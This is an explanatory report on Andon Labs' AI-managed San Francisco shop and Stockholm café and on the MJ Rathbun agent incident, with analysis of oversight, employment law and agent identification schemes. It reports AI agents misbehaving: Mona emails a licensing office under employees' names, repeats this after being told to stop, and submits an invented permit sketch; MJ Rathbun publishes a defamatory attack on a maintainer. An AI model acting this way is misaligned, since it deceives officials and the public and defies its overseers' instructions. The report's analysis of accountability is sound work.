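Three years' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000. Luna's whole budget of $100,000 would cover a little over 13 months, with nothing left for stock or wages. Luna wrote in its post that if the store fails, "it's my failure", but the landlord would seek any unpaid rent from whoever signed the lease.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders rightly thought this unlikely. The shop had lost $13,000 by late April, The Star reported (Sources gives about the same figure as the amount Luna had spent), and $62,000 after four months, according to The Hustle. Between those dates it must have lost around $14,000 a month. At that pace the rest of the $100,000 would run out around the start of November 2026, unless sales improved or Andon Labs put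 in more money.

Some of the loss came from bad buying. Luna ordered mugs that came out misprinted and $700 worth of prints of its own art, and it often reordered products that were not selling. But even a much better buyer would have struggled. The shop is open 56 hours a week, and staffing it with one clerk at the wages Luna pays costs between $5,300 and $5,800 a month. Rent brings the total to about $13,000 a month before the shop buys any stock.

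Luna told Sherwood News that it was aiming for an average margin in the mid-30s, which would leave about 35 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods. To cover the rent and one clerk, the shop would have to sell about $37,000 a month, the equivalent of 44 of its $28 mugs every day. The blogger from iter.ca considered trying to trick Luna over the telephone. One reason not to was that the shop had no other customers and both employees would have heard.

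Andon Labs can treat these losses as a cost of research. Its main business is testing models for AI developers before release, and Johnson told Axios that the shop was "not pushing sales". The employees are protected because their jobs do not depend on the shop making a profit. But because Andon Labs does not rely on the shop's sales, it lacks one reason ordinary shops have to listen to complaints. It learns from Luna's mistakes even when they drive customers away.

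Luna was still running the shop in mid-September 2026. Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that it was still losing money and that its employees were content. According to a summary by technews (2026), *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, Andon Labs acknowledged in a post that month that both the shop and its Stockholm café were losing money, partly because of high rents and wages. The company said that its agents had improved with each better model and that it expected the businesses to become profitable eventually. It was also opening Pion, the platform its agents run on, to outside users through a waiting list. Those users will be able to give an agent a bank account, a telephone and a business to run, but many of them will not be able to treat a $62,000 loss as a research expense.

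## The first dismissal at Andon Market: who made the decision

Humans at Andon Labs approved and carried out the first dismissal at Andon Market, on Luna's recommendation. They had first raised the matter of an employee who kept arriving late. Luna proposed a milder response, and recommended dismissal only after they reminded it of earlier warnings. On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired the employee, and the company knew of no earlier case of an AI boss doing this. Headlines followed, such as Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) in TIME.

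### From the handbook to the dismissal

Luna wrote the employee handbook six days before it hired the worker, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report in The Decoder. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna was still using the handbook in the spring. Moneywise reported that Luna updated it after a security camera showed an employee on a smartphone during a slow period. Andon Labs said the handbook later "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

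The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, the worker was alone and arrived 68 minutes late, so the shop opened late. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals.

Reports disagree about whether Luna gave warnings in those months. Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, wrote that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, found the same in the conversation logs that Andon Labs published. But the consultant Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, wrote that Luna let every late shift pass without a warning. The logs are better evidence. Goryachev may have been thinking of Andon Labs' earlier report that Luna and Mona, its agent in Stockholm, gave no warnings for a combined 27 unexcused late arrivals.

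Andon Labs' founders said they were monitoring every interaction, and the company could have stepped in at any point. But according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Petersson said the company's oversight was meant to let the system show what it could do, not to steer it as it worked.

Eventually someone at Andon Labs did steer Luna. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the request, which asked Luna to conduct "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". A manager who received that message from head office would probably guess the expected answer. Luna found the rule but still proposed only a warning (verbal according to TechFeed, formal according to Ynetnews). The human then pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna reviewed the full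 history and recommended dismissal, offering a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and decided to dismiss the worker. This was the last point at which anyone could have kept the worker in the job.

It is less clear who told the worker. Stan and Pandey both wrote that humans carried out the dismissal, but Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that Luna ran the process and told the worker and the other staff. Both accounts could be right if Luna wrote the messages and Andon Labs ended the employment.

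Besides lateness, Luna's recommendation listed breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. According to Barmann, Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card, then forbade it, and the worker went anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the worker was about to leave the shop with nobody in it. A worker who wanted to contest the dismissal would need to know which of these reasons had counted, because each has a different answer. The answer to the spending breach, for example, might be that Luna had first approved the trip.

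### Did an AI fire a human?

Most accounts say Luna made the decision. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), a December podcast episode, still says so. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), another machine-written database entry, calls the case the first known instance of an AI manager firing staff, but also says humans were involved in the final decision. Barmann thought the humans seemed to have led Luna to the decision.

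The humans made more difference to the outcome than Luna did. Without them, Luna would probably have kept forgiving the worker, since it proposed only a warning even when it could see its own rule. Without Luna, the worker would probably have lost the job sooner, since Petersson thought that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier".

Petersson's account gives Luna a larger role. He told Business Insider, as Pandey reported, that Andon Labs would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that it saw no need to here "because the firing was warranted". On this account, Luna made the decision and the humans chose not to veto it. But Andon Labs judged that the dismissal was warranted and then carried it out, as a manager does when approving one. Its review also came after two rounds of prompting, so Andon Labs was assessing a recommendation it had helped to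 produce.

The outcome also depended on which model Andon Labs had chosen. The company replayed the case with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently, but GPT-5.6 Terra never did. GPT-4o, an older model that critics had faulted for flattering its users, chose dismissal in only 20% of runs in a later test. The replays presumably included the humans' prompts. If so, they show how models answer when someone asks whether to dismiss a worker, and leave open whether any of them would have raised the lateness unasked. (Reports differ even on the model that Luna was using: The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, Stan Claude Sonnet 4.6.)

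Humans also made the final decision on the replacement. Luna wanted to hire a candidate who had missed the first interview appointment. It could not reach any of the candidate's referees, but it arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then required at least one reference before any hire, and the candidate did not get the job. In the replays, all 21 runs first favoured hiring, and 17 still did after the failed reference checks and the trial shift, which suggests that another model would not have helped much. The reference requirement worked better than another round of questions because Luna could not use its own reasoning to override it.

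### What employment by Andon Labs protects

Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer, so they have guaranteed pay and the ordinary rights of employees. If Luna loses track of a worker's hours, or the shop sells nothing for a week, the worker can still claim wages from a company that has money and can be sued. Andon Labs also bears the legal risk of Luna's mistakes. TechFeed reported that Luna once approved shifts on seven consecutive days, and California law can require extra pay for the seventh. Andon Labs would owe any extra pay even if nobody there had looked at the schedule.

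The pay guarantee did not protect workers from dismissal. Humans reviewed the dismissal, so Andon Labs literally kept its launch promise about livelihoods, which Fortune also quoted. But the reviewers were also running an experiment on how Luna would handle such a case. Unlike an ordinary employer, Andon Labs benefited from being first to let an AI fire someone, because it gained a research result and a good deal of press coverage. That is a reason to want a reviewer who has no stake in the experiment.

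Under this arrangement, Luna still manages the staff each day. It sets their shifts, watches them through the cameras and decides which lapses to record. An employee who objects can write to Luna, but needs to know whom to contact at Andon Labs if Luna disagrees. Goryachev usefully suggests testing whether any workplace with automated management can immediately name the person an employee can ask about a decision.

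### What the staff and Petersson made of it

According to The Hustle, both employees and Andon Labs have called the company's AI bosses "kind, but sometimes dumb". But Ynetnews reported that employees described working under an AI manager as "nauseating" and "disgusting". At least the first word seems to come from one person, Felix Carson, who told TIME that he found the arrangement nauseating but needed the job. In the version given by InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), Carson added that having the money to do something did not mean the industry should do it. This is an objection to having an AI boss at all, so making Luna kinder or smarter would not resolve it.

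Petersson drew almost the opposite lesson from the dismissal. He told Business Insider that the experiment had shown that agents often fail to act unless someone prompts them, not that an AI is more ruthless than a human boss or worse for the employee. He is probably right that most shop managers would have acted sooner, though no human manager ran the shop for comparison. But acting sooner need not have meant firing the worker sooner. A manager who had talked with the worker after the third late arrival might have solved the problem, or at least learned why the worker was late.

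He blamed some of the shop's losses on the same leniency, according to Ynetnews, which put the balance at $61,200 of the original $100,000, a loss of nearly $40,000. The Hustle reported a loss of $62,000, but it seems to have mistaken the balance for the loss, so the shop was probably losing about $9,000 a month rather than $14,000. A photograph that KQED published in December fits the lower rate. It shows $26,247.21 on the shop's tablet, and if that is the money left, the shop had lost about $9,200 a month over eight months.

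Petersson expects AI bosses to become harsher. He told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless and to follow goals, and that if such models can fire people, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in". In the replays, the stronger models chose dismissal more often, which is consistent with his worry. It is equally consistent with stronger models being better at applying a written policy to a long record of breaches.

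### The law on automated dismissal

Most employment in California is "at will", meaning that either side can end it at any time without giving a reason. Andon Labs therefore did not need Luna's list of offences to dismiss the worker, but it could not do so for an unlawful reason, such as race, disability or a complaint about wages. A careful reviewer would ask why the worker was late, because dismissing someone for lateness caused by a disability or protected sick leave can be unlawful. An employer may also have to keep its promises about discipline, and Californian courts have sometimes found such promises in employee handbooks. A rule that Luna drafted could conceivably bind Andon Labs.

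California's rules on automated decisions add to these limits, but they do not require a human to make the decision. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply the ban on employment discrimination to automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. They cover software that helps a human decide as well as software that decides alone, so Luna's recommendation would fall under them whoever made the final decision.

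State senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses" bill would have gone further by requiring human oversight when employers promote, demote, discipline or fire workers, according to Fortune (2025). The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. McNerney introduced a successor in 2026, but Californian statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so it would not have applied to a dismissal in August.

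Further rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency will apply to employers from 1 January 2027. Companies that use automated technology for important decisions, including dismissals, will have to tell workers in advance, let them opt out or appeal to a human, and explain on request how they used the technology. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a human must understand the system's output, review it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Andon Labs' review might well pass this test, in which case the new rights would not apply. The company may also be too small for the rules, which mainly cover businesses with annual revenue above about $26 million or personal data on at least 100,000 people.

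American courts have dealt more with automated hiring than with automated firing. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law review, discusses Mobley v. Workday, in which a rejected applicant alleged that screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. The court let the claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. According to the article, dismissals by software will probably lead to claims for wrongful termination.

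The European Union does require a human decision, but only for some workers. Under its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must take any decision to end a platform worker's contract or close their account. The worker must receive written reasons and have access to a contact person at the platform, and can request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The directive responds to delivery and ride-hailing apps, whose algorithms were cutting off workers well before Luna existed. It covers companies that organise individuals' work at customers' request through an app or website. An ordinary shop or café does not fit that description, so the directive does not protect baristas at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, though it may protect couriers who collect orders there.

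The barista has other protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to employers generally, restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. The restriction can apply even when a human signs off. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, and a lawyer could argue the same about an agent's recommendation if a manager accepts whatever the agent recommends. Unlike California law, Swedish law also requires an employer to have objective reasons for a dismissal.

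### Months with nothing to approve

These laws all concern a decision to dismiss, but Luna's worst failure was making no decision for months. An approval gate could not have helped, because it can only hold back an action, and Luna took none when the worker came late. No single morning was clearly the mistake, either. One late arrival hardly matters, and almost anyone would say that the manager should have acted after 17, but reasonable managers would disagree about when to act in between.

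The handbook did set a threshold of three late arrivals in 30 days. But only Luna was applying the handbook, and Luna no longer had it. Goryachev points out that most monitoring reviews what an agent did, and proposes a regular report of every policy the agent has not enforced at all. This is a good idea, but it might have failed here because Luna had recorded six late arrivals and apparently given some warnings, so the policy would not have looked unused. A more reliable check would be a few lines of ordinary software, outside the agent and its memory, that could count late arrivals in the shift records and alert a human at the third within 30 days. That works only for rules with a number in them, so it would not have detected that nobody had asked the worker what was wrong.

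The law usually holds people responsible for failing to act only if they had a duty to act, and Andon Labs had no general legal duty to discipline a late employee. But it has other duties that Luna could neglect in the same way. For example, employers in California must act promptly if they know or should know about harassment between colleagues. Suppose an employee reports harassment to Luna on Slack, and Luna replies kindly, makes a note and never retrieves it. Andon Labs made Luna the manager its staff report to, so it could hardly defend itself by saying that no human had seen the complaint. Yet nobody at the company would have approved Luna's failure to act, or necessarily known about it.

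Luna's inaction also makes the dismissal harder to justify to the worker, who could reasonably have taken 11 unrecorded late arrivals to mean that lateness mattered little. If a colleague had been late as often and kept the job, a lawyer might argue that the lateness was a pretext. Luna could not reliably explain why it had not acted sooner, since it had lost the rule and may never have considered whether to act. Anyone at Andon Labs who had been watching would have to explain why they waited.

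## Andon Café in Stockholm: officials and suppliers who had to deal with the agent

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026 with the agent Mona in charge, Business Today (2026) reported. To get the permits and daily deliveries a café needs, Mona wrote to officials and suppliers who had never agreed to take part in an experiment. Andon Market's customers and employees had some choice about dealing with Luna, because they had walked in or applied for jobs there.

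Andon Labs gave Mona basic instructions to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them, according to the Associated Press article *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026). Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Mona disclosed in the first line of its job advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona also invited some candidates to in-person interviews, which it could not have attended.

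Customers can avoid Mona more easily than they can avoid Luna, because the baristas take orders. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* describes ordering by telephone as an alternative. A handset on the wall connects customers to Mona, but when Nextgov/FCW's columnist picked it up in June, nothing happened. The barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, offered to relay the questions. A customer with a complaint about Mona would then have relied on one of its subordinates to pass it on. A woman from Andon Labs lives nearby and looks after the till and the technical side, but she rarely comes in.

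Brooks reported that the café started with a little over $21,000 and had less than $5,000 left by 11 May. Much of the money was spent on setting up. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, a $13,000 deposit fell due early on, which would explain most of the spending if it came out of the same budget. Sales in the first two weeks came to 44,000 kronor, or about $4,660. Mona had sold one customer 300 coffees to give away, for $952, and had charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. If the two-week total includes these deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

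The headline's claim that the café had "boomed" was premature. In June a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting sum of 300,000, about $28,000. That starting sum is higher than Brooks's figure, perhaps because Andon Labs had added money. Qahwa World reported 50 to 80 visitors a day at first. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by 12 November most days brought fewer than 10 purchases. On many days the café took in no more from customers than it spent on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. Andon Labs must be paying the baristas out of other money.

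### The police and the invented street

A Swedish business that wants to put tables on a public pavement needs permission from the police, who consult the municipality. The agent, Mona, applied through the police's online service and included a sketch it had generated without ever having seen the street outside the café. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. The blog post *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes this story from Andon Labs' own account.

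Mona made up a drawing when it could have asked someone in Stockholm to go outside with a tape measure, as a human owner could have done. Human café owners presumably send in bad sketches too, and returning them is ordinary work for a permit office. The police noticed the problem this time, but they might have approved a wrong sketch that looked more plausible. The first person to discover the mistake might then have been someone in a wheelchair who could not get past the tables.

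### Suppliers and the word "emergency"

Mona's suppliers had at least agreed to sell to the café. Mona missed the main wholesaler's deadlines five times, PYMNTS reported, and then paid for expensive rush orders from a grocery delivery service. A barista came in on his day off for one that arrived at 5 a.m. Mona also placed ten orders with a supplier of disposables within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. When it realised it had made a mistake, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY", asking to cancel or change the order.

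Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told Brooks that Mona probably got orders wrong because old ones drop out of its context window. The café paid for most of the mistaken orders, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, which the baristas displayed on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. But suppliers' staff also had to read Mona's emails, work out which one was current and perhaps stop a delivery.

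A human manager who sent suppliers emergency emails every week would probably become embarrassed, or notice that a supplier had stopped being friendly. Mona, the AI agent, can easily send another email. Suppliers may reasonably start to ignore these emails, which would be dangerous if one of them were about spoiled milk.

Better models may not solve this. By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Grzelczak found that it now checked the stock down to the box. But it had also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, door code or place to leave the boxes. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

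### Emails in employees' names

Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee because, according to PYMNTS, it reasoned that officials would respond faster to a human name. After being told to stop, it did the same thing under a different colleague's name. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* also reports that Mona repeated the impersonation, but neither account mentions whether the café got a licence.

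Using employees' names was worse than the sketch because the police could compare a drawing with the street, whereas the licensing office had no easy way to tell that the name on an email was false. The name also mattered because Swedish municipalities grant alcohol licences only to applicants they consider suitable, and they look into the people behind the business. An official who received one of these emails would have thought they had reached a human at the company. If they had replied to ask who would refuse to serve a drunk customer, Mona might have answered that too, still under the employee's name. The employees had their names on statements to a public authority that they had not written and may not have seen.

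Deceiving a licensing authority can be a crime. In London, a businessman pleaded guilty in April 2026 to making a false statement by generating two emails about the nightclub Heaven, whose licence was under review, according to *Heaven nightclub*, a case note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW. The emails were among many AI-generated complaints, and the licensing committee had to hear evidence on whether the supposed writers existed. The comparison with Mona is rough, because English law applied and a human was behind the emails. Nobody at Andon Labs seems to have asked Mona to impersonate anyone, but that excuse is weaker for the second impersonation, because the company already knew about the first and had apparently relied on telling Mona not to do it again.

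It is unclear why the instruction failed. Mona may have lost it, as it lost track of its orders, or may have thought the instruction applied only to the first colleague's name.

### What BankID stops

Swedes usually prove who they are online with BankID, an electronic identity system that a group of banks developed. Monperrus, a software researcher, describes it as almost a monopoly. Banks issue a BankID to customers who have a Swedish personal identity number. To log in or sign something online, the customer confirms it in a phone app with a code, a fingerprint or their face. Mona has no identity number and cannot be a bank's customer, so a human had to complete this step whenever a service required BankID.

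An employee could not lawfully lend Mona their BankID to solve this. Using someone else's BankID counts as forgery and can in theory lead to two years in prison, according to a report by Länsstyrelsen, Sweden's regional state administration. The police service for outdoor seating did not require BankID, so Mona could complete the application without a human.

Identity checks are useful because they limit an agent even when it forgets or ignores its instructions. Andon Labs told Mona to stop using colleagues' names, but this worked only if Mona complied. If the licensing office had accepted messages only from people logged in with BankID, Mona could not have posed as a colleague without that colleague's phone and code.

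But BankID shows only who signed an application, and the signer may not have read it. A busy employee could submit one without opening the attachment containing Mona's invented street, much as someone presumably completed the newsroom's PlayStation purchase. Even so, the police would have had the name of a person to call, and most people look more carefully at something they have to sign.

Requiring BankID everywhere would shut out some people as well as agents. The Länsstyrelsen report describes a woman who is afraid to make her own payments and wants to manage her money without BankID. Someone who has just moved to Sweden to open a café may not have BankID yet. For a pavement permit, the police could instead ask for the name and telephone number of a human who has visited the site, and call some of these contacts to check. Mona could make up a name, but it would have more trouble providing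 someone who could answer the phone and describe the street.

### Willison's objection

Willison enjoyed the stories about eggs and tomatoes. He objected to the emails to suppliers and the sketch sent to the police because these experiments "steal time from people" who have not opted in. He thought the café was much worse than AI Village, an experiment whose agents had infuriated the programmer Rob Pike, because Pike had only received an unsolicited email of thanks. He thinks the people who run such experiments should stay in the loop for outbound actions that affect others.

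Willison's rule that a human should approve outbound actions would have stopped the impersonation, because an employee reviewing the email would have noticed a colleague's name at the bottom. It would probably have stopped the sketch too, if the reviewer knew the street. The "EMERGENCY" emails are a harder case, because the supplier already had the wrong order and holding back the cancellation would only have made things worse. But an order is also an outbound action, so under the rule a human should have approved it before it was sent. For a café with two baristas, reviewing these actions might take a few minutes a day. The reviewer would have to be available before the bakeries' deadlines, which Mona sometimes missed even without waiting for anyone.

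Andon Labs would lose some of what it wants to learn. PYMNTS reported that the company describes the café as a controlled environment for finding out how agents fail before others deploy them without oversight. Hanna Petersson told Brooks that AI will be a big part of society and that the company wants to see which ethical questions arise when AI employs people and runs a business. This is a serious argument, because if companies are going to use such agents anyway, it is better for a research company to discover and publish that they impersonate colleagues than for a less open business to discover it and say nothing.

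The argument is weaker where a simulation would have worked as well. Andon Labs runs its vending simulation hundreds of times to see what a model does, according to Sources. Brooks mentions that an agent in such a simulation lied to suppliers about competitors' prices, so Andon Labs could already study how agents deceive outsiders without involving a real supplier. The real café did reveal things that a simulation's designer might not have thought of, such as a police service that an agent could use without identifying itself. But after the first impersonation, Andon Labs knew what to look for. It could have built a simulated licensing office to test whether an instruction would stop Mona from impersonating anyone again, and routed Mona's contact with the real office through a human in the meantime.

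Calling the experiment "controlled" is generous, because Andon Labs controlled the budget and protected its employees' pay but gave officials and suppliers no such protection. Andon Labs could have asked the suppliers whether they minded dealing with an AI, and told the authorities that an AI was writing to them and which human to call. The experiment would have been slightly less natural, but officials could have reached a human from the start.

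One returned application and some confusing emails have probably done little harm so far in a city the size of Stockholm. Willison's objection may matter more as the practice spreads beyond Mona. Andon Labs is opening its platform to outside users, whose agents may write to the same kinds of offices, and most of those users will have no research to offer in return.

### Who answers for the food

Lukas Petersson told a Fortune conference that Swedish labour protection authorities had scrutinised the café and that it had passed, Lichtenberg reported. The article relies on Petersson's word and does not name the authority or give its findings. Brooks reported that Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. According to Happy Mag, it also forgot holiday requests and asked staff to pay business expenses with their own credit cards. The inspectors may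 not have known about any of this. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), a machine-written database entry, is inconsistent, first reporting no direct harm and then referring to violations of labour rights. Labour inspectors assess the employer, so a pass would mean they were satisfied with Andon Labs, not that they had approved Mona as a manager.

A labour inspection also provides little evidence about whether the sandwiches are safe. Emrah Karakaya, an associate professor of industrial economics at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. He also said that without the right organisation around the agent, overlooked mistakes could harm people.

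Something similar to his example had already happened at the café. Grzelczak wanted a proper fridge for the sandwiches, but Mona checked the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead. Mona agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance only after he pointed out that they were going bad before anyone bought them. Mona had decided how to keep the food cold, and the safeguard was a barista who noticed the sandwiches spoiling and spoke up.

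EU food law makes the "food business operator" responsible for meeting its requirements, and defines the operator as the person or company that controls the food business, which here means the deployer. Mona cannot be the operator because an AI agent is not a legal person, and a barista who makes sandwiches cannot be because they do not control the business. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* explains that food businesses in Sweden must register with the authorities before they open and can face sanctions. Inspectors should therefore have the operator's name on file.

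The press coverage does not identify who holds the café's permits. Brooks writes that Mona "secured" permits for food handling and outdoor seating, but this can only mean that it did the paperwork. The Northern Voices does not name who registered the café either. Andon Labs signed the lease, according to PYMNTS, so the holder is most likely Andon Labs or a Swedish company it owns. Anyone can check by asking the city for the food registration and the police for the seating permit, since such documents are generally public in Sweden. A customer who falls ill may need only the till receipt, which in Sweden has to show the seller's name and company registration number.

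## An agent whose deployer could not be found

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had no equivalent of the Stockholm café's till receipt to give him a company's name. MJ Rathbun was not a business, and its deployer seems to have been a private individual. But the case shows how much ordinary things like a lease, an employer and a street address help people who deal with Luna and Mona find out who deployed them.

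### The attack and the search

Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. He wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that poor contributions written with AI had been taking up the maintainers' time, so they accepted new code only if a human who understood it was involved. MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the request. He had set the task aside for beginners and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it.

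The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent had looked up his personal information and searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and it presented some invented details as fact. It later apologised but left the post online. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

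Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article about the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologised. The article was the second false publication about Shambaugh within days but, unlike the first, it had a publisher he could complain to.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers. No company controls these agents or can switch them off, and people can set one up without giving their name. Shambaugh therefore appealed to the deployer on his blog, offering to let them reply anonymously, and asked other OpenClaw users to check what their agents had been doing. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone who claimed to be the deployer to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts.

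A reader showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub, the website where matplotlib's developers work. He found that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it did not show whose software it was. In one comment, the agent wrote that it had been deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was its own account. Luna's claim to own Andon Market was also wrong, but people could check it.

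### What the deployer said

The deployer came forward, still anonymously, about six days after the attack. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's fourth post, reports that the deployer described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They usually sent it replies of five to ten words. When it told them about a comment on its code, they would answer "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to the attack, they told it to act more professionally and kept it running.

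The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, but their statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is probably a slip for "did not", but it reverses the meaning on the most important point. If the deployer were identified, a court could make them clarify this under oath.

The deployer also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down if it was right. It also included an invitation for the agent to edit the file, and the deployer did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the deployer had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent. How much the deployer is to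 blame depends on which of these happened, but in all three cases Shambaugh would have had to identify whoever was responsible before he could collect damages.

He got very little remedy. He spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own version of events, which he could do because he had the time and already understood how such agents worked. He asked the deployer to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. In the United States he could probably have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to disclose what it knew, but that would have been expensive for a volunteer, and the account might have led only to a disposable email address. The developers of the models could not have told him much, because the deployer had switched between several models and no one company saw everything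 the agent did.

An artist whom Luna defamed would be much better placed than Shambaugh to find the deployer, even without Luna's help. Andon Market's home page does not name Andon Labs, but the shop's landlord knows who signed the lease, its employees know who pays them, and a bank has presumably checked who holds the account that receives its card payments. An agent that sells only online has no landlord or clerks, and Andon Labs' platform, Pion, may make such businesses easier to start. Their customers could still trace the payment, but a person the agent only wrote about would be in much the same position as Shambaugh.

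### Identifiers, registers and credentials

Shambaugh called for rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had already proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system (roughly, one chat session). The ID would combine a unique string with information such as the model's documentation, past incidents and links to any instances it had created. Whoever dealt with the agent would receive the ID along with its messages. Regulators and auditors could obtain it later, and some details, such as the user's identity, might be open only to the authorities. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates sub-agents to make scam calls, and the police follow the linked IDs back to the person who started the first agent.

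Such an ID fails if someone can forge it or attach it to a different agent. Digital signatures make this harder. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. But signatures do not help when an agent has no ID. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that a user could build their own system from several companies' models without those companies noticing, which is close to what MJ Rathbun's deployer did.

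A chat session is also an awkward unit for identifying a shop. Claudius ran as several branches at once, and a customer waiting for a refund needs to identify the business, whichever branch promised the refund. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and other co-authors, comes closer to meeting this need with "identity binding", which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent. Its example is a company run by agents, each with at least one human who can answer for it. People who deal with the company, or a mediator, can find out who that human is.

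A register would keep these links in one place. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop that August, in which an agent carries something like a licence plate. Its deployer registers with a third party, which records the legal person behind the agent, the models it uses and what it may do. Someone dealing with the agent can ignore the plate, confirm that it exists or ask for parts of the record. The most sensitive details, including the legal person's name, can stay with a neutral holder until a legal process requires their release. The plates are "pairwise", which normally means that the agent shows each party a different one. This protects privacy, but two suppliers cheated by the same agent could not tell from their plates that it was the same one, and would have to ask the register.

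Registration would start as a voluntary industry practice, so a deployer who expected complaints could stay out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises a scheme by the legal scholar Werbach that encourages deployers to register the agent's function, permissions and responsible deployer by giving them legal protections if they do. The registered deployer may still be a company with no money. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a type of company that humans would own and only agents would operate, and warn that deployers could use legal personhood for agents to escape liability.

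Signed credentials record who authorised an agent to do what. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for the action. At present, agents often use a human's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the human and the agent, so that a service can tell them apart. Signed authorisation is most developed in payment systems. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's protocol ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction, so permission to buy 300 cups should not cover an order for 6,000 napkins.

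The service that receives a credential can check it, but there may be no register where anyone else can look it up. Credentials would have helped Stockholm's alcohol licensing office, which Mona emailed under colleagues' names, if the office had insisted on them. Blog readers do not ask the author for a credential, so the system would not have helped Shambaugh. Someone could also steal the secret key, or reuse an old authorisation if the system does not limit it to one use. A credential shows only that the agent had permission, and Luna had every permission it needed to order 1,000 toilet seat covers.

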